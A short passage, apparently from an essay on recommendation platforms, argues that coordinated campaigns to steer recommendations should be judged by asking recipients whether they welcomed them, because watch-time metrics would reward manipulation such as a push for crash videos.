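A platform could instead judge a campaign by its effect on the people who receive the recommendations. If knife fans are glad to get knife videos, it hardly matters that football fans arranged it. But the platform would have to ask them whether they were glad, because judging by watch time would make a coordinated push for crash videos look like a success.
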